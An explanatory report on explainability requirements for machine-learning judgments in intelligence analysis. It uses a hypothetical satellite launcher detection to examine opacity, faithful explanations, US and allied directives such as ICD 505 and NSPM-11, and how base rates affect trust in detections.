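# Explainability requirements for model-based intelligence judgments

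## How models enter intelligence analysis and what counts as an explanation

Intelligence agencies collect far more images, messages and documents than their staff can look at, so they use machine-learning models to find objects in satellite images, sort intercepted messages, translate speech, match identities across databases and draft text. Developers train a machine-learning model by showing it many labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Explainability requirements are the rules and professional expectations about what explanation an agency must be able to give, and to whom, for a judgment that relies on a model's output. These requirements are hard to meet because people cannot follow the workings of many of these models, and because much of the material around an intelligence judgment is secret.

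### A launcher in a satellite image

In a hypothetical case, an agency receives 4,000 satellite images of a border region overnight. A model trained on pictures of military vehicles draws a box around anything that resembles a mobile missile launcher and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. One box, around a vehicle at the edge of a quarry, has a score of 0.91. This output is a detection, which marks a thing, a topic or a person as present in an image, a message or a dataset. The score can be read as a probability only if testing shows that about nine in ten boxes with such scores contain launchers.

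The system ranks the night's images by score, and an analyst opens the top sixty. This sorting, called triage, determines which images people look at first and, in practice, which ones nobody looks at. The model's influence is largest and least visible at this stage. If it had missed the vehicle, nobody would have opened the image, and there would be no output to explain.

The analyst enlarges the picture, compares it with earlier pictures of the quarry, checks whether other reporting places a missile unit nearby, and concludes that the vehicle is probably a launcher. A UK government guide, *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, compares this kind of work to that of a detective, who finds links between physical evidence and patterns of behaviour. The resulting written judgment, with its evidence and statement of confidence, is called finished analysis. A reviewer,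 usually a more senior analyst, reads the draft before it leaves the agency. It then goes to the customer, the official or commander who receives intelligence and acts on it. In this case the customer is a commander, who orders an air strike that destroys the vehicle.

Three months later the owner of the quarry complains that the vehicle was a truck-mounted crane. An inspector general opens a file. Inspectors general, courts and parliamentary committees are overseers, bodies that check an agency's work. The inspector asks why the agency reported a launcher. The analyst can account for the comparison with earlier pictures and the reporting on the missile unit, but possibly nobody can account for the box.

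### How far agencies had gone by 2026

The first steps of that story are ordinary practice at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and mapping. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate director for operations, described the process in June 2026 in remarks reported in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Computer vision processes images first and helps analysts know which ones to look at, and the analyst then works out "what it means". NGA feeds the analysts' observations back into its AI systems, so a mistaken confirmation of the quarry launcher could affect later detections. NGA works this way because of the volume of data it receives, which its director forecast will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 in testimony to the US House of Representatives (Bredenkamp, 2026, *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*).

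In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that the agency was circulating intelligence labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), which marks products that no human has handled. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label also shows whether a machine did the exploitation (extracting intelligence from the image) or the dissemination.

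The CIA has moved in the same direction with text. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement, which is more than Defense One attributes to Ellis. Ellis also said that the planned AI "coworkers" would not do the analysts' thinking but would help to draft key judgments and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. US analysts know such standards chiefly from Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. On June 30, CIA director Ratcliffe similarly promised "smart risks" with the technology and insisted that only people can decide which path to follow (*Director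 Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026).

At the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, a language programme identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages so that analysts can triage millions of intercepts, according to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks. These are mostly officials' own accounts, so they are better evidence of how widely agencies use models than of how well the models perform. The Cipher Brief article also lists questions that remain open inside the agencies, including how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to attach to a machine-generated insight.

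### Why the makers cannot read their own model

The launcher detector is a neural network. It turns an image into a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and passes the list through a series of layers. A layer takes its input x, multiplies it by a grid of weights W, adds a list of offsets b and applies a simple function f, for instance one that replaces every negative result with zero:

y = f(Wx + b)

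The output y becomes the input of the next layer, and the last layer produces the score. A typical detector has tens of millions of weights.

Training sets the values of the weights, starting from random numbers. Each time the network gets a labelled image wrong, a procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and after many such shifts the network mostly agrees with the labels. The developers wrote the training procedure and picked the images, but the code contains no rule about launchers. The information that separates a launcher from a crane is spread over a very large number of weights, which also take part in other detections. An engineer could print every multiplication behind the 0.91 and confirm that the arithmetic is correct, but the inspector still could not tell from the printout whether the network had responded to the vehicle's shape,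 its shadow or the quarry.

The network is an opaque model, or black box, because people cannot follow the path from input to output even with full access to its code and weights. A supplier's refusal to share its code is a separate obstacle, and sharing the code would not make the network readable. Intelligence agencies can face both obstacles. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that in 2026 NGA's deputy director said his agency lacked the time and expertise to develop its own frontier models and asked companies to supply them.

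### Four replies to the inspector

The inspector's "why" could draw four quite different replies from the agency, and it is common to mistake one for another.

An explanation of a single output accounts for the 0.91 score on this image. For an opaque model, it is usually a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output, for example by covering parts of the image in turn and recording how far the score drops. The explanation applies only to this image, and the network may respond to something else in the next one.

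Understanding the whole model means being able to work out how it will behave on any input. A much simpler detector might give three points for eight wheels and two for a long tube, subtract four for a visible crane hook, and flag a launcher at five points or more. Anyone can read all its rules and compute its result by hand. Such a model is interpretable by design, and its rules also explain each output. But explaining a thousand separate detections by a neural network does not establish how it will behave on the next input.

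Traceability means keeping a record of the data, model version and steps behind an output. In the quarry case, the log would show which satellite took the picture and when, which model version ran on it, who opened the image and what that person wrote. With the picture and the same model version, the inspector could rerun the detection and get 0.91 again, but the log would not explain why the model produced that number.

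Validation tests a model on known cases to measure how often it is right under stated conditions. Suppose the agency had tested its detector on 500 images with launchers and 500 without, and the detector had found 450 of the launchers and put a false box on 25 of the other images. Those figures describe the detector's performance across the test set, but they cannot show whether the quarry image is one of its errors, and they apply to the quarry only if the test images resembled it. *AI and Senior Managers* (2021), from the UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), cautions that a model built on data from one moment may not give relevant outputs later. In 2026, NGA opened a campaign, running to July 21, to accredit computer-vision models. Accreditation is a formal approval for use. It would normally rely on validation, and it does not require that anyone can explain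 a particular detection.

An agency can have any of these without the others. The point-scoring detector is readable but would still flag a crane whose hook was out of sight. The neural network might pass every test even if its developers could not explain why it drew any particular box. An official who calls a system "explainable" because it keeps good logs is describing traceability.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

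Even an explanation of the right kind can mislead. Suppose the software prints the caption "eight-wheeled chassis, raised launch tube" under the box. The analyst sees something like a tube in the picture and accepts the caption. Later the developers paint the vehicle out of the image, leave the cleared gravel pad and access track in place, and run the network again. The score falls only from 0.91 to 0.88. The network had responded almost entirely to the pad and the track, perhaps because the launchers in its training pictures usually stood on such pads.

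The caption was plausible, because it looked convincing to a competent person, but it was not faithful, because it did not reflect what actually produced the output. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. A heat map that highlighted bare gravel would look like a software fault to most analysts, yet it would be the faithful explanation, and the useful one, because it would show them that a crane on the same pad could score just as high.

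An analyst can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it, but testing whether it is faithful to the model takes an experiment, such as painting the vehicle out of the image. Evidence of plausibility therefore does little to establish faithfulness. CREST's *AI and System Developers* notes that saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over an image, are popular and intuitive to users, but cautions that what people understand and expect has to match how the system performs. Fluent text raises the same concern. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that generative models create many "convincing-but-wrong hypotheses" and that analysts' own products may then contain coherent explanations and confident language that mimic human reasoning.

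### What makes an explanation useful

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who receives it. CREST's 2021 report *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis* is the fullest treatment of usefulness written for intelligence work. It defines explanation as the process by which the parties to an exchange establish and maintain common ground. On this view, the parties can be people, or a person and a system, and an explanation succeeds when both sides attend to the same features and agree on why those features matter.

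CREST distinguishes three levels at which a feature can matter. A cluster is a set of features that typically occur together, such as a long vehicle, a cleared pad and a fuel truck. A belief is a reason they occur together, for instance that launcher crews need firm, level ground and support close by. A policy justifies the belief and ties it to action, such as warning a commander at once. A heat map only points at features, leaving the analyst to supply the belief and the policy.

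Under the five resulting guidelines, explanations should include relevant causes, include relevant features, suit the audience's knowledge and goals, involve the person who receives them, and, where necessary, give that person something to act on. Chris Baber, who led the work, and his team emphasize the last point in CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves*. They argue that an explanation should cover the reasons for the decision and its effect on people's beliefs and actions, as well as the algorithms and data.

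The guidelines contain no separate test of faithfulness. The closest is the demand that a cause be able to affect directly the event being explained, and whether an explanation meets it depends on which event that is. Eight wheels and a launch tube are good grounds for believing that a launcher is present, but they did not produce the network's score. A caption citing them could therefore meet most of the guidelines as an explanation of the scene without explaining the detection at all. The report is a conceptual framework, with references that range from David Hume to the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations that follow its guidelines lead analysts to better decisions.

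### Five audiences

CREST's guideline on audience directly affects the quarry case because five people ask about the same detection and have different decisions to make.

| Audience | Decision | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether to accept the detection | What in the image drove the score; how often the model is right on images like this one; where it is known to fail |
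| Reviewer | Whether the draft can go out | Which statements rest on the model and which on the analyst's own observation; whether the judgment would stand without the detection |
| Customer | Whether and how to act | How confident the agency is; how large a part the model played; what would change the judgment |
| Overseer | Whether the agency acted properly | The record of data, model version, steps and people; the test results that the agency had at the time |
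| Affected person | Whether to challenge the outcome | What the agency concluded and on what grounds, in terms the person can rebut; where to take the challenge |

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports assessment for ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study of how to present AI-derived intelligence to senior decision-makers. The resulting report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, uses the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for insights that derive "in part or in whole" from machine-learning analysis or generative AI. That definition covers the quarry report, but it would also cover a report in which one minor detection supported a conclusion that six human sources had already established. The commander would need to know which kind of report he or she had received.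 NGA's label helps somewhat, because it has separate entries for exploitation and dissemination.

The affected person is worst placed in nearly every respect. The analyst can run the model again on an altered image, the commander can call the agency, and the inspector can demand the log. The quarry owner has probably never heard of the detection, and the agency might expose the secret sources and methods it uses to obtain intelligence if it explained its grounds in full. CREST advises that explanations should be interactive, but that requires someone who will answer questions.

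## What the written rules require

The analyst, the commander, the inspector and the quarry owner need different things from the agency, and a few documents determine how much it has to give them. None of the main US intelligence rules in force in late 2026 requires an agency to explain why a model produced a particular output. Agencies must describe their sources, keep records, test their systems and hold people responsible for the results. Explaining outputs comes up mainly in ethics guidance and in a Pentagon directive on weapons. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 withdrew some of the texts that the other rules relied on.

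### Analytic standards that predate the models

*Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in January 2015, sets nine tradecraft standards for every US intelligence analytic product. The directive does not mention AI, so analysts have to fit a model's output into categories designed for informants, intercepts and photographs.

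The first standard concerns the quality and credibility of "underlying sources, data, and methodologies". Analysts should identify what a judgment rests on and describe whatever affects the quality of those sources and methods, such as accuracy, age, validation and possible deception by an adversary. A launcher detector counts as a methodology, so the report in the quarry case should have mentioned it and, ideally, its test record. The analyst could meet the standard with validation alone, without knowing why the detector gave the box a score of 0.91.

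An agency might defend this by comparing the model to an informant. Analysts report an informant's track record, motives and access (whether he was in a position to know) without explaining his mind. But an opaque model's access is harder to establish. An officer can ask an informant whether he saw the launcher himself or only heard that a convoy had gone to the quarry. A detector that responded to a gravel pad is like the informant who only heard about the convoy, and its error rates will not reveal this if launchers and pads also appear together in the test images. On a strict reading, describing the quality of such a source requires some explanation of its output, although ICD 203 does not explicitly require one.

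The second standard covers uncertainty. Analysts must choose from a fixed list of terms for likelihood, in which "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. A model score of 0.91 falls in that range, but only a suitable test record could justify writing "very likely" on the basis of the score. The analyst must also explain where the uncertainty comes from, which a score alone does not show. ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence, and does not allow a product to combine the two in one sentence. A reader could interpret a model's score as either likelihood or confidence.

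Analysts must also separate underlying information from assumptions and judgments. In an older report, the photograph was the information and "this is a launcher" was the judgment. When a detector classifies the object before the analyst opens the image, that classification is already a judgment, and an analyst who then writes "imagery shows a launcher" presents it as information. If the analyst treats the detection as an assumption, under ICD 203 the product should explain what happens to the conclusion if the assumption proves wrong, so that the commander knows whether the judgment depends on the detection.

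The standard on clear argument requires coherent reasoning, relevant supporting intelligence and an acknowledgement of significant contrary information. It covers the analyst's reasoning, which the analyst can write down, but not the model's workings. The nine standards do little to regulate triage because they govern analytic products, and images that nobody opens are not used in those products.

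### ICD 505: audits, records and the power to say no

Avril Haines signed ICD 505, the intelligence community's directive on AI, on January 17, 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. ODNI later amended it to reflect President Trump's first-day orders, chiefly on diversity programmes. The amended text, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), still sets detailed requirements for models.

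Agencies must periodically audit their AI for performance and for compliance with guidance, and their staff must be able to verify the results. They must also test for unexpected shifts in performance, continuously or at intervals that each agency sets, and enter every model in a registry. An agency could meet all these requirements with a network that nobody can interpret. The inspector in the quarry case would get the model version, the test results and the audit history, which is most of what an overseer needs.

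Agencies must also maintain data traceability across AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". This is simple for the launcher detector, which takes one image and outputs a few boxes. The qualifier matters more for a language model that condenses thousands of cables into a paragraph, because a sentence may not trace to any single cable.

Another clause allows staff to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI-derived findings when appropriate, but it does not require anyone to give them grounds for doing so. The analyst could have rejected the quarry box because an earlier picture showed a crane at work there, but would have had to find that picture unaided. The clause also does not help when the model misses a launcher, because there is no finding to reject.

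Agencies must tell recipients when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" data, for instance through a watermark, unless operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. ICD 505 does not define "substantially influenced". Because an analyst confirmed the detection in the quarry report, two agencies could reasonably label that report differently. The label also does not show how much the model contributed or how reliable the model is.

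The clause that comes closest to requiring explanation does so indirectly. It requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that their staff can meet analytic standards, including ICD 203 and its companion on sourcing, ICD 206. If an agency fielded a detector without measuring its errors on terrain like the quarry, its analysts could not describe the quality of their methodology, and the agency would arguably breach ICD 505 as well as ICD 203. Staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI, so the analyst must answer for the launcher judgment even if nobody can explain why the detector drew the box.

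### The texts that do mention explanation

ODNI published the Principles of AI Ethics for the Intelligence Community in July 2020, along with a longer AI Ethics Framework. The transparency principle commits agencies to appropriate openness with the public and customers about their AI methods and uses, within the limits of security, technology and law. It covers methods in general, not individual outputs. The Framework is more direct, saying that agencies should use explainable and understandable methods, as far as practicable, so that users, overseers and, where appropriate, the public understand how and why an AI system generated its outputs. It also lists questions for project teams, including what level of explainability a system's purpose requires and how to secure it when an outside company built the model.

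The Framework is guidance, and a team can answer its questions by deciding that the purpose calls for very little explanation. But ICD 505 gives it some force by requiring agencies to adhere to this ethics guidance "or successor documents" as part of their safeguards for privacy and civil liberties. That requirement probably matters most for systems that process Americans' data and least for a launcher detector trained on foreign quarries.

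The Pentagon adopted its own AI principles in February 2020. They also apply to NGA and the NSA, which are part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, and the methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. This goes somewhat beyond keeping a log of events, since people are also expected to understand the system. But general knowledge of how a detector works would meet that expectation.

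The Department of Defense added the word "explainable" to a binding text in January 2023, when it revised Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive's ethical provisions call for technologies and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by, and "explainable by relevant personnel". This wording identifies who must be able to give an explanation but doesn't specify who may ask for one or how much it must cover. Breaking Defense reported that the revision, which grew from 15 pages to 24, added ethical principles and a flowchart for officials without imposing major new limits on developers.

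The directive also governs weapons rather than intelligence reports, so the quarry detector, which fed a report, would most likely fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted that, a detector whose output feeds targeting could come under the explainability wording.

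Responsible-AI principles depend on the people who apply them, whether or not the principles are binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on October 14, 2026 on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. It surveyed ten officials, four of whom said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memo, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. The office that handles education on the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. Ten officials are a small sample from more than 300 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review,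 also said the tenets are "a memo" that the department signalled should be implemented, not an instruction.

America's allies use similar language. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle called "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of review procedures and of verification and validation. The principle requires less than its name suggests, because an ally could satisfy it largely through testing and documentation. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936 in November 2024 to turn its AI ethics principles into directions for staff. Under the "understanding" principle, relevant people must appropriately understand both systems and their outputs, and designers must build in the means to do so. When the ministry introduced the principles in 2022, it conceded that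 some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, and it accepted an audit of the system or its outputs if that satisfied the officials accountable for the system. JSP 936 binds defence staff, so it does not extend to GCHQ.

### NSPM-11 and its four adjectives

In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which set policy on AI in national security (White House, 2024). Its companion framework, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, covered new and existing AI in national security systems and required agencies to catalogue and monitor high-impact uses. On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced both with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which puts faster adoption first.

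NSPM-11 requires agencies to assure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. None of the memorandum's definitions of these four terms depends on knowing why a model gave an output. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. Steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives, which developers can do through further training without being able to interpret the weights. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. The words "explainable", "transparent" and "traceable" do not appear among the requirements.

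Such testing could still have exposed the fault in the quarry detector. A robustness test with launchers on bare roads and cranes on gravel pads would have shown that the network responded to the pads, and the agency could then have retrained or withdrawn it. Controllability is harder in intelligence work because monitoring outcomes requires finding out what was true. The agency learned about the crane only because its owner complained.

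The memorandum is firmer on accountability. Commanders, directors and heads of agencies remain answerable for lawful use, including the protection of Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also pairs robust and controllable systems with clear lines of accountability. Unlike the older texts, NSPM-11 requires neither traceability nor understanding.

| Text | Standing in late 2026 | Explanation | Traceability | Testing |
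|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 (2015) | Binding on US analytic products | Of the analyst's reasoning, not the model's | Sources and methodologies identified | Validation is one factor in source quality |
| IC Principles and Framework (2020) | Guidance, which ICD 505 cites | How and why outputs arose, as far as practicable | Documentation and version records | Yes |
| Pentagon principles (2020) | Department policy | General understanding of the technology | Yes | Yes |
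| NATO principle (2021) | Commitment by allies | "Appropriately understandable" | Yes | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding on weapon systems; replacement overdue | "Explainable by relevant personnel" | Auditable technologies and data | Yes |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Binding on UK defence | Appropriate understanding of systems and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| ICD 505 (2025) | Binding, with some clauses in doubt | None directly | As far as practicable | Yes |
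| NSPM-11 (2026) | Binding on US national security agencies | None | None | Yes |

### Continuity or removed safeguards

Commentators disagreed about how much the memorandum had changed. Four days after the signing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, released *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which argues that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law while pushing agencies to deploy AI faster. Small Wars Journal, an online journal on irregular conflict, saw more continuity. It considered what the memorandum kept from NSM-25 (human accountability and the language on civil liberties) as notable as what it dropped (the multi-layered review before deployment).

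The continuity reading is stronger for explanation in the narrow sense. NSM-25 had listed lack of transparency among the risks agencies should manage, but it gave analysts no right to know why a model had drawn a particular box. EPIC's reading better fits the procedures around the model. Impact assessments and reviews before deployment produce documents that an inspector would look for after a mistaken strike. The 2024 framework had also prohibited agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers. The CIA has now used AI to generate a report, and the remaining community-wide rule on telling readers about AI use is in ICD 505, which has exceptions for operations, security and secret sources.

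Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association takes a third position in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare 2026), grouping NSPM-11 with an executive order on AI security issued on June 2 and seeing in the pair a "more cautious, custodial stance". He is comparing them with the administration's earlier policy of leaving AI companies fairly free, whereas EPIC is concerned with what the memorandum took away, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

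Congress could write firmer rules than either president has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* ends with steps for lawmakers. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 already contains nearly two dozen AI provisions (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Many speed up adoption, but others direct the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks for its own use of AI.

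### How much of ICD 505 still binds

NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without listing what that phrase covers. It probably does not cover ICD 505, although that reading is plausible because the directive's opening section presents it as advancing the goals of NSM-25 and the 2024 framework. ODNI issued ICD 505 under the National Security Act, an intelligence authorization act and Executive Order 12333, none of which depends on NSM-25. NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to update their policies once the new guidance is out, which would make little sense if the old policies had already lapsed.

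On that reading, the self-contained clauses still apply unless ODNI has replaced them. They include the duties to audit, test, maintain data traceability, tell recipients about AI influence and let staff reject a finding. The 2020 ethics documents probably remain in effect too, since they predate NSM-25 by four years.

Two operative clauses of Haines's directive rely on NSM-25 and the 2024 framework, which have been rescinded. One requires agencies to carry out impact assessments consistent with both texts and with guidance from ODNI's civil liberties officer, which may be the only one of the three still in force. The other requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to maintain a risk management framework that incorporates the use restrictions and minimum practices of the rescinded texts. The officer may add other practices, so this clause could still impose requirements, but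 the minimum that the directive guaranteed is gone.

ICD 505 exempts AI that anyone can use free of charge from everything except the second clause, provided the agency uses it unmodified and on the public's terms. The directive's rules on audit, traceability and notification therefore do not cover an analyst who lawfully consults a free public chatbot, and the second clause refers to documents that the president has since withdrawn.

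### The documents that were due

NSPM-11 left much of the detail to later documents. A policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex and an update of Directive 3000.09 were due within 90 days, by about September 3, 2026. Standard methods for testing AI were due within 120 days, by about October 3. Neither the governance policy nor the updated directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026.

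The governance policy would matter most to analysts, because ICD 505 and agencies' own rules have to be revised to match the memorandum once the new guidance exists. The White House budget office shares the task of drafting the policy with the Committee on National Security Systems, whose structure the president described in a separate cybersecurity memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*. The drafters must keep the policy close to M-25-21, the 2025 rules for civilian agencies, "to the extent appropriate." For high-impact AI, those rules require testing before deployment, impact assessments and a route of appeal. A policy that followed them closely could restore some of what NSM-25 had required, but the qualifier leaves the drafters free to omit it.

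It is unclear whether the test methods met their deadline. The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit them to two White House officials for review, "at appropriate classification levels", and publication follows only "where appropriate". The methods could be complete and in use without any public record.

An unpublished version of Directive 3000.09 is less likely because earlier versions were public, but the Pentagon has withheld related rules. In April 2026, it approved a new doctrine for choosing military targets without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account. The doctrine envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide any.

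The Pentagon can publicly require precise records when it wants them. Since September 8, 2026, its software teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, so that others can trace the AI-driven parts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That instruction covers software and does not apply to a launcher report.

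The update of 3000.09 was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026) argued for a limited revision of its definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 2023 wording on explainability stands until the Pentagon issues a replacement. NSPM-11 requires the new version to respect the chain of command and operational authorities and to be consistent with the memorandum's own policy. A version without the word "explainable" could meet all of these conditions.

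## Acting on a detection nobody can explain

The written rules, especially NSPM-11, mainly require testing, so an analyst can satisfy them with a detection from a model that has a good test record, even if nobody can explain what produced the detection. Some philosophers of medicine and computer simulation argue that such a record is enough reason to believe the model's output. That argument is weaker for intelligence work than for medicine, mainly because the targets are rare and their owners try to hide them.

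### The case for trusting a track record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The ethicist Alex John London uses this example in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue against choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one. Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or mistaken, and treatments that made sense in theory have proved useless or harmful when researchers tested them. In London's view, patients are safest when researchers test a system carefully and doctors use it only for the task and conditions the tests covered.

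In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek generalized the idea as computational reliabilism. They argued that a person may justifiably believe the result of a computer process that is right most of the time, even if nobody can follow its steps. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, from checks that results hold up when inputs or assumptions vary, from the history of successes and failures, and from experts who know the field. An agency could gather all of this for its launcher detector. When Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the view to medical AI in 2021, they added that reliability can justify a doctor in believing an output but does not by itself justify acting on it.

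Detection dogs are a closer comparison than drugs because a dog, like a model, sorts individual cases, and its handler can't say exactly what it smelled. *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a US Supreme Court decision, held that a dog's good performance in a certification or training programme can give police enough reason to trust its alert, although a defendant may contest the evidence. The alert in that case justified searching a truck. Nobody proposed to convict the driver on the alert alone, and the search would show whether the dog was right.

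Instruments are a weaker comparison. A pilot may not understand an altimeter, but the engineers who built it do and can work out when it will fail, whereas nobody understands an opaque model well enough to do the same.

### When the record stops applying

Human bodies change slowly, so a drug trial stays informative for years. Tests of a launcher detector can go out of date when snow covers the ground, a new satellite renders shadows differently, or an army buys a longer truck. ICD 505 requires agencies to test for shifts in performance, but to do that they need images whose contents they know. Misses are especially hard to find. Suppose that four of the night's 4,000 images contain launchers and the detector finds 90 percent of them. It then misses an average of 0.4 launchers a night, among nearly 4,000 images it didn't mark. If analysts opened 40 of those images at random every night, they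 would find a missed launcher about once in 250 nights. If the detector deteriorated until it found only 45 percent, they would find one about once in 45 nights. An agency can do better by adding old pictures of launchers to the nightly images, but that measures performance only on old launchers.

Armies, unlike diseases, disguise themselves to avoid detection. An opponent who guessed that the detector responded to gravel pads could build empty pads and park the launchers under trees. The detector's test record would not predict its accuracy against such tricks, because nobody had arranged the test images to fool it. Decoys fool human analysts too, but analysts differ from one another, while a trick that works on a model works on every image the model processes. An explanation would help where more ordinary testing would not, because an analyst who knew that the detector relied on pads would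 be suspicious of a row of new, empty ones.

Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to a single case. Suppose the detector puts false boxes on 1 percent of images without launchers, or 40 images a night. On one night, 40 of the images without launchers show a crane or heavy truck on a gravel pad, and the detector boxes half of them. The other 20 false boxes come from the remaining 3,956 images. The false-alarm rate is 1 percent overall but 50 percent for cranes and heavy trucks on gravel pads, a group that includes the quarry owner's crane.

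The test images may differ from the target in ways nobody has noticed. They were also labelled by people, so if the labellers all mistook a certain crane for a launcher, the detector could repeat the mistake and still score well. The usual remedy is to compare the model with human experts, though DGI, which organises conferences on geospatial intelligence, cautions in a blog post that matching experts is neither simple nor always the right goal. A detector as accurate as an analyst would produce many more false alarms, because it looks at many more images.

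Defenders of the reliability argument can answer much of this by narrowing the claim. They would test the detector separately on deserts, forests and quarries, and switch it off anywhere else. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) cites a similar principle from the US standards institute NIST, that a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. But it is hard to know which conditions matter. Before the crane, the agency would probably have tested for terrain, weather and camera angle, and left out gravel pads. To find out that pads mattered, somebody had to examine what the detector was responding to, or be lucky in the choice of test images.

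### How often a box is right

Even a test record that applies perfectly is not enough to establish how likely a particular detection is to be right, because that also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among the cases examined. In its test, the quarry detector found 450 of 500 launchers and put false boxes on 25 of 500 images without launchers, so about 95 percent of its boxes were right. Half of the test images contained launchers, but perhaps one in 1,000 images from the border does, so a much smaller share of the detector's boxes would be right there.

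Suppose the developers have since cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent. Four of the night's 4,000 images contain launchers, and the detector finds 3.6 of them on average. It also puts boxes on about 40 of the other 3,996. About 8 percent of the boxes (3.6 of 43.6) are therefore right, compared with less than 2 percent at the old false-alarm rate.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule in the form that uses odds:

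odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if a launcher is there, divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none. For the detector it is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The odds of a launcher are 1 to 999 before the detection and 90 to 999 after it, which is again a probability of about 8 percent. At a known missile base where half the images contain launchers, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and the same detection would be correct about 99 percent of the time.

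The likelihood ratio also quantifies the crane problem. If the detector boxes half of all trucks on gravel pads, a box around a vehicle on a pad has a ratio of only 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8, and the analyst learns almost nothing from it.

### What a second source adds

A radar satellite passes over the quarry the next morning. Suppose its software flags 80 percent of launchers and 4 percent of other vehicles, a likelihood ratio of 20. If it flags this vehicle, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the odds that the vehicle is a launcher rise from 90:999 to 1,800:999, a probability of about 64 percent. A flag from another independent source of the same quality would raise the probability to about 97 percent.

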